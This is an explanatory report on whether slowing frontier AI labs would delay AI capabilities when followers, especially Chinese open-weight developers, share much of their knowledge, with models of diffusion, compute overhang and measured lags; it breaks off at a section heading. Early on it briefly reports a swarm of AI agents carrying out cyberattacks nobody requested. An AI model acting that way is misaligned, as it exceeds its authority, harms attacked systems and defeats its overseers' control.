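# Can AI progress be slowed by restricting the leading labs when the knowledge is widely spread?

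## What a restriction on frontier labs would leave untouched

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many other developers work behind them, including Chinese companies, university groups and volunteers, and these followers know much of what the frontier labs know. Plans to slow AI down for safety usually start with the frontier labs because there are few of them and most are subject to one government. How much such a plan would slow AI as a whole depends on what the followers could do with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

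The question became pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that summer that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

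### Delay, lag and follower speed

If a government makes the frontier labs slow down, the delay is how much later a given capability, such as the ability to run a month-long software project unaided, first appears anywhere in the world. People often use two more familiar numbers in its place.

A restriction can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than it lasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, holding back one large training run for six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

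The other stand-in is the lag, the time a follower's model takes to match a frontier model's capability, at present several months on most measures. But that lag arises while the frontier labs run at full speed and followers can read their papers and query their models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking what the gap between the United States and China would be if the American companies slowed down. They divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and training on the outputs of American models. Slowing the American labs leaves the homegrown part untouched, along with some of the US-derived part, since smuggled chips work whether or not those labs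 slow down.

The delay from a restriction depends heavily on the follower speed, which is how fast followers would advance without new results or models from the frontier labs, as a fraction of the frontier's present pace. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier labs would reach a capability in 12 months, that followers trail by six months, and that the labs stop work altogether. Followers moving at the frontier's present pace would get there in 18 months, so the delay would equal their six-month lag. At half that pace they would take 36 months, a delay of two years, and at a quarter they would take 72 months, a delay of five years.

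If the labs slow down without stopping, they may still arrive first. Write T for the months the frontier labs would have needed, L for the lag, s for the follower speed and p for the fraction of their normal pace that the labs keep up. Then

delay = min(T/p, (T + L)/s) − T.

If the labs run at half speed, the delay in the example is at most 12 months, however slow the followers are, and it falls to six months if the followers match the frontier's old pace. The formula is crude because it assumes that followers move at a constant speed, although they would have existing results to copy only until they reached today's frontier. Labs that slow down rather than stop would also keep producing new results that followers could use.

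### What it takes to build a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Once training ends, the weights are in effect the model, and they fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, whether or not the data and code are also public. The maker of a closed model keeps the file private, and outsiders can use the model only through the maker's service, if at all.

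In pretraining, developers feed the network a vast amount of text, images and other material, and it learns general patterns of language and fact, typically by predicting the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer. A growing share of recent gains in capability has come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, which lets a model work through a problem in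 steps before answering.

All of this draws on five ingredients, and they differ a good deal in how easily someone else can get hold of them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the same survey by the law blog Inside Privacy. Compute can't be copied, and a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others. This is the main reason a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final training run is only part of that cost. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, many of which test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one.

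Much training data comes from the public internet, and people can copy a finished dataset as easily as any other file, but cleaning and labelling the data takes a lot of human work. For reinforcement learning, developers also need large stocks of tasks with reliable scoring, which they build or buy.

Algorithms are the methods used to build a model, including the network's design, the training recipe and the way of scoring attempts. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. An algorithm is expensive to discover but easy to share, since a few pages or a conversation may be enough. Putting it to use takes longer. Epoch AI notes that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would make further progress.

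Engineering skill is needed to turn a written method into a working training run. It includes keeping thousands of chips busy at once and telling a bad idea from a bug. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal contact rather than from written descriptions. The people who have this skill are the fifth ingredient, and they are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

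Finished weights and known algorithms are very easy to copy, and so is data once somebody has prepared it. Skill moves only as fast as the people who have it, and compute cannot be copied at all. A restriction on the frontier labs can limit what they add to the common stock from now on, but it cannot recall what is already there, and it does not affect the followers' own computers unless it also covers chips. How reassuring this is depends on which ingredient is scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that compute matters most, because new methods spread, or get stolen, too quickly to give either country a lasting edge. If so, followers with few chips will stay slow however much they know. But Chinese companies have put much of their effort into getting more out of each chip, as Brookings describes, and every gain of that kind makes compute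 less of a constraint.

### Who stays outside, and how knowledge reaches them

The strongest group outside a restriction on the frontier labs would be the open-weight developers, most of them Chinese. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five most-used models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent access to hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. These companies have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Companies also switch between open and closed release. Epoch AI lists Baidu as moving towards open release, and Meta and Alibaba as showing signs of moving away from it. A rule for American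 companies would therefore leave out a different set of developers than a rule for closed models.

Academic labs, the next group, have little compute and usually publish their work. They can also move quickly. A small university team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Few volunteers or small firms can afford to pretrain a large model, so they mostly take an open-weight one and train it further for their own purposes. That work can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Lawmakers may well deliberately exempt universities and small firms. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic welcomed industry proposals for mandatory safety tests that would entirely exempt less capable models, such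 as those from startups and academia.

Knowledge travels from the frontier labs to these groups by five routes:

1. Researchers read the papers a frontier lab publishes, or piece a method together from hints and public remarks, and build their own version.
2. When a leading developer releases a model's weights, anyone can study the model and train it further, and the developer can never withdraw it.
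3. People change jobs and take their tacit knowledge along, as researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral did.
4. Followers use a rival's model, collect its answers and train their own model on them, a technique that developers call distillation.
5. Spies, hackers or disloyal employees steal code, methods or the weights themselves.

If the frontier labs stopped developing new models tomorrow, their published papers would still be available, downloaded weights would remain on thousands of disks, and former employees would keep their knowledge. Distillation could continue for as long as the labs sold access, but it needs a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best one available. Theft is limited in a similar way, because a thief can take only what exists. Followers could probably get close to today's frontier using what the labs have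 already done, but to go further they would have to make their own discoveries.

*America First*, a commentary from mid-2026, makes the optimistic case that slowing the American labs might slow everyone, without a treaty, if Chinese progress follows American progress. It acknowledges that this is speculation and that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques American labs have since adopted. Epoch AI leans towards the view that followers depend on the leaders. Google and OpenAI produced language models built on the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current systems), scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training compute, and models that reason step by step. Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to keep making more discoveries, because discoveries require experiments.

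That is decent evidence about the present division of labour, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the leaders slowed down. A company that can copy a method within months has little reason to use scarce chips to find it first, so followers might discover more than they have so far if they had to. They would still lack compute for experiments, though, and that shortage would matter more once nobody else was running the experiments for them.

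### Three aims that come apart

People want to restrict the frontier labs with different aims in mind, and a measure that serves one aim may do nothing for another.

Pacing mainly aims to delay the most capable model, wherever it appears. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to make models safe. Whether a follower publishes its weights hardly matters for this purpose. Anthropic made this point about China in its July statement, saying that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

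Delaying wide access means delaying when capabilities that already exist at the frontier become cheap and downloadable. That timing depends mostly on followers' release decisions and the price of hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. It also describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Slowing the frontier labs now would not prevent such attacks, because the model's weights are already public. It could delay wide access to the next level of capability, but only by delaying the development of that level.

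The third aim is to reduce the number of companies at the frontier, so that fewer have to be inspected or sign any agreement. Slowing the leaders tends to work against this. In the earlier example, the leading labs drop to half speed while followers six months behind keep up the frontier's old pace. The followers catch up after a year, and from then on a deal among the original leaders no longer covers every lab at the frontier. Chip export controls, by contrast, can keep a country's companies away from the frontier without slowing the leaders at all. Anthropic supports these controls mainly to stop authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than the United States has.

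## Models of how capabilities spread from leaders to followers

The cost of training an AI system to a fixed level of performance falls every year. In 2017 a developer needed more than $1,000 of computing to train a program that labelled photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 the same result cost $5. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use figures like these to work out who gets a new capability and when. In the simplest version of their model, followers catch up because the same money buys a better AI system each year, without anyone copying or stealing a rival's.

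### Why the largest spender stays ahead

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance falls as chips improve and algorithms become more efficient. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Pilz and colleagues combine both trends into one curve, which shows the performance a developer can get for each level of spending on training compute. The whole curve shifts upward over time.

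Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the shift. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same budget.

Their example has three developers. The first spends heavily to push the frontier, the second is a company that spends a fair amount without trying to lead, and the third is an individual or a small academic group. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain threshold, and at the start no one can afford to train such a model. At time 1, efficiency has improved enough that the largest spender can. The other two have better models than before but still fall short. The company reaches X at time 2 and the individual at time 3, by which point the largest spender has moved well past it. The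 efficiency gains that let the individual train a model with X have also improved the leader's models. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute, noting that a tenfold gap stays the same if a new trick helps both sides equally.

The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the efficiency gains at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to press reports. Leaders also keep their best methods private. Both practices widen the gap, while published weights narrow it by giving small developers models they could not afford to train.

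Pilz and colleagues also discuss ceilings on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, the leaders could gain little from greater efficiency, and smaller developers could catch up. A cap on the frontier labs would act as a ceiling for those labs alone. The access effect would let followers reach the cap, and nothing in the model would stop them from passing it.

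How soon they passed it would depend on where efficiency gains come from, but in the formal model efficiency simply rises with time. If most new methods come from the frontier labs, as Epoch AI believes, slowing those labs would also slow the fall in costs that lets followers catch up.

### How long efficiency gains alone would take

The model leads to a rough formula for the lag. Suppose a frontier lab reached some level of capability with R times as much compute as a follower can spend, and that algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year. After t years, the follower's compute goes g^t times as far as it did at the start. The follower reaches the leader's old level when g^t = R, so

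t = ln(R) / ln(g).

The formula can be applied to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, so the ratio R is 10. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the formula gives a lag of about 15 months. If it rises threefold, the lag is about 25 months.

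DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Over four months, general efficiency gains of threefold to sixfold a year make compute go 1.4 to 1.8 times as far. If the compute gap was tenfold, something else has to account for the remaining factor of 5.5 to 7. General efficiency gains would have to reach a thousandfold a year to close the whole gap in that time.

The unexplained part may be smaller. Epoch AI's guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Most of the compute in the guess went into that earlier model, so one could fairly measure R1's lag from GPT-4o's release, which makes it eight months instead of four. The unexplained factor would then be between 3 and 5. A follower's compute budget can also grow. If it doubles every year while efficiency triples, the predicted lag drops from 25 months to 15.

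The value of g is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. Even if g is tenfold a year, the lag is still one year.

One way to get closer to the observed lag is to measure how fast the cost of reaching a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, does this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The median of its estimates is a 16-fold fall per year. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A follower would close a tenfold gap in nine months at the 20-fold rate and in five months at the 200-fold rate.

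A catch-up rate presumably includes the advantages of coming second, such as knowing that an approach works and having a stronger model to learn from. This makes it better than the general rate for estimating current lags, but poor for predicting how followers would progress with nobody ahead of them, because those advantages would run out.

### What happens if the leaders slow down

The formula in the previous section took a capability and gave the date of its arrival. The same assumptions can also show how far the world would have got by a given date. Measure progress in months of frontier work at today's pace. The leaders keep up a fraction p of that pace, while followers start L months behind and move at speed s. After m months, the best model in the world stands at the larger of

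p × m and s × m − L.

Suppose, for example, that the leaders stop completely and that L is four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a slightly shorter lag of 93 days for the best open-weight model. Two years later, the position would be as follows.

| Follower speed | Progress after 24 months | Delay at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months' worth | 4 months |
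| 0.75 | 14 months' worth | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months' worth | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 2 months' worth | 22 months |
| 0 | none | 24 months |

If progress continues at half speed, the best model in the world after two years is one the leaders would have built in month 8, so it arrives 16 months late. Later capabilities are delayed longer, and the one originally due in month 24 arrives in month 56, 32 months late. In the bottom row, followers depend wholly on the leaders and progress stops, though in practice the followers would first copy whatever the leaders had left behind.

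Once followers have passed the stopped leaders, the delay after m months is L + (1 − s) × m, where L is the followers' lag and s is their speed. The lag adds a fixed amount to the delay, while lost speed adds more every month. Over two years, doubling the lag from four months to eight adds four months to the delay, but halving follower speed from 1 to 0.5 adds twelve. A short lag therefore does not by itself show that a restriction would fail. A company four months behind might be doing first-rate research of its own, or it might be copying almost everything.

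If leaders stop, followers take L/s to catch up, which can be much longer than the lead L. Lifland compares the slowdown needed with the lead itself, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. With a six-month lead, followers would take three years to catch up only if their speed s were one sixth. Lifland's conclusion therefore holds unless Chinese companies depend very heavily on the leaders.

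Lifland's own group, the AI Futures Project, thinks followers are fairly dependent on leaders. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026, puts the raw US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Those figures imply a follower speed between one third and two thirds of the leader's. They also suggest that if the United States stopped until China caught up and then resumed at full speed, later advances would come about a year late.

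*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a second estimate, based on compute: a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. The Chinese lab therefore works at about 0.53 times the American lab's speed. If the same relation held for a tenfold gap in compute, the figure would be about 0.3.

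The two estimates overlap, which is mildly encouraging, but both are judgements, and neither is based on observing followers work without a leader. The AI Futures Project's figure covers progress up to today's frontier, where Chinese companies would still have American work to copy. They might well be slower beyond it. *America First* lists how much of each non-American release depends on American models among the metrics it would be good to have.

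How much followers depend on leaders also matters if the leaders slow down without stopping. Suppose half of the followers' progress is their own and half comes from the leaders' work, and the leaders drop to half speed. Followers then move at three quarters of the old pace, and with a four-month lag they catch up after 16 months. They can then no longer gain from the leaders' work, so they continue at half speed, level with the leaders. After two years the world has made 12 months of progress at the old pace, the same as it would have made without the followers. Followers would pull ahead only if they could do more than half the work themselves.

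### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats speeds as constant, but they have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts text from OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026, this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. If the frontier is speeding up in general, a follower that keeps a constant lag must be speeding up too. But we can't tell from the lag whether the follower is speeding up through its own research or because there is more to copy.

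AI now helps with AI research, which is one likely cause of changing speeds. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to gain more from this than their rivals, because they can run more copies of better models. A restriction could reduce that advantage by keeping the leaders from building models that are better at AI research. Followers would get more help from their own models as those improved, so a follower speed of one half might not stay constant.

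Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the effect. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was given unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the company thinks its rivals can still learn a good deal from it.

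Restricting the leading labs could also speed up followers by shifting money and staff to them. If investors expected the capped labs to earn less, they might back followers instead, and ambitious researchers might go with the money. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that some critics instead fear a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate those companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. Much would depend on whether a rule applied only to the leaders or also put costs on smaller firms.

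### Catch-up growth from idle compute

When a restriction ends, the leaders may recover some of the progress they missed. During the restriction, chip makers keep producing better chips, and researchers may keep finding better methods, while the largest training runs stay small. This creates a compute overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines as the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The overhang leads to rapid progress only if a government suddenly lifts the restriction or labs find a way around it.

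AI Impacts, a research group, describes two extreme cases of what could follow a pause. In one, labs resume at their old rate, so a year's pause delays later progress by a year. In the other, labs catch up to where they would have been without the pause, and the leaders regain their lead. Someone who thinks a pause is pointless because labs would catch up this way (the "overhang" argument) should therefore worry less that it would give China the lead. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between. A pause makes it harder to catch up fully because a lab learns from each training run how to do a larger one, and a lab without new models also misses out on revenue, recruits and data.

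*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and supporting software. A commenter replied that the first large training run after a three-year pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger. This estimate multiplies a factor of 64 from three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, by 64 from better algorithms and 8 from bigger budgets. The figure for chips looks far too high. If price-performance doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, it would improve less than threefold in three years. The total increase would still be more than a thousandfold, provided research on algorithms continues at full speed.

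There is little historical support for a jump like that. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 with the war. Engines kept improving in the meantime, and jet-powered cars brought two years of very fast gains from 1963, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

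The same post suggests why catch-up is rare: governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and skilled people leave, and suppliers lose a major customer. These reasons apply more to a long ban on a whole industry than to a year's restriction on a few labs. Those labs would keep selling their existing models, and their competitors would keep buying chips. Some catch-up therefore seems likely after a short restriction, so the lasting delay would be smaller than the delay when the restriction ended.

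## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest to measure because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and ten months. They vary partly because the lag differs from skill to skill and partly because people measure it in different ways.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

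A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark soon stops distinguishing the best models, because they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

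Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Judged by score alone, K2.6 was level with the frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro's release, five months earlier. After that, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a lag measured on the day of a big open release will look shorter than the average.

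The scores also contain error. Epoch AI allows for this by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating every model's score each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier would take almost seven months to gain that much at 14 points a year.

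In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of around three months since January 2023 (more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). It had also used a different method, measuring for each score how long open-weight models took to reach it after closed ones had. The increase from three months to four is therefore poor evidence that the lag has grown. Both averages also hide large variations. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in the summer of 2024.

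### Public and private tests

The lag can also be measured on individual benchmarks, as the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 passed several such scores in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Measured this way on 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

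The likely reason is that a model can score higher on a public benchmark if its developer trains it on similar tasks or fails to remove the questions from the training data. All developers do some of this, but makers of open-weight models may do more because they depend on published scores to get noticed. Closed labs also have more paying customers to tell them what works.

Government testers have found the same pattern. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests beforehand, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

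| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
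| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model keeps up with closed models on science and mathematics questions, where every strong model now scores 90% or more, but falls well behind on the puzzles and on PortBench. It also does badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so private questions can't explain the whole lag, and some of it must depend on the subject.

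CAISI turns such results into one score with a method from exam design. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results, weighting five subjects equally. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds.

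CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the next leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than GPT-5.2. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.8's 61%.

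Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the private questions in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, which may have inflated closed models' scores. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Still, CAISI ran both Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of their makers' published scores, so poor hosting can't explain its results. For a restriction meant to delay dangerous capabilities, lags of six to eight months are probably a better guide than Epoch AI's four.

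### Hacking, long tasks and other skills

An average over many skills can hide a large lag in one of them, and governments have studied hacking most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older. UK AISI also used simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

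GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. In July the two governments tested Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

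Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October, open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities closed models had six to seven months earlier. The leading open-weight model was then GLM-5.3. This is consistent with UK AISI's shorter figure for narrow tasks, because the tests and models were different and open-weight models now had the April jump to make up.

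A lag in hacking can also be deliberate. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights in the autumn (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model's hacking score therefore understates what Moonshot knows how to build.

Outside hacking, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

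METR's time horizon is a measure closer to practical usefulness. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a trend line through METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months on this trend, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can at the same date. Open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, the gap would close in under a year. These estimates are weakly supported because METR has tested few open-weight models. One of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, roughly level with a Claude model more than eight months older.

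Most of these comparisons don't account for price. UK AISI let every model read and write up to the same amount of text in the simulated network. Using the full allowance cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the makers' advertised prices. With the same dollar budget, the open-weight models could have made more attempts, and the lag might well have been shorter.

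### Whether followers are catching up faster

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research company SemiAnalysis argue that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, because each era had its own benchmarks. The first was about making models larger, the second about step-by-step reasoning, and the third, which is ongoing, about agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era, they take the first important closed model and measure how long open-weight models took to match its average score. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

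This trend has only three points, and the last depends on a choice of starting model. Cloutier and colleagues begin the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released the following month, scored higher on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with that model instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the last two eras. The method also measures how long open-weight models take to match the first model of an era, and by then the leading labs have released better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era.

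*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that whether open-weight models appear to be catching up depends on the choice of test. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag was flat at just under five months.

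On 3 December, the lag was 93 days, as Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Yet K3.1 Pro had looked almost level six weeks earlier. At its launch in October, the programmer Simon Willison reported, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But it wasn't yet an open-weight model. Moonshot launched it as a paid service on 23 October and scheduled the release of the weights for 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The lag differs by 12 days depending on which of these dates is used.

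High scores at launch have misled people before. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5. That same month, the British and American testers found K3 well short of the best closed models at hacking. K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

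In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert estimated that open models consistently trailed closed ones by about six months and expected the lag to stay between six and nine months. Lambert develops open models and is one of their best-known advocates, so the estimate is unlikely to reflect a bias against them. Evidence since then mostly suggests that the lag rises and falls with each release, with no clear long-term trend.

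### Models that companies keep to themselves

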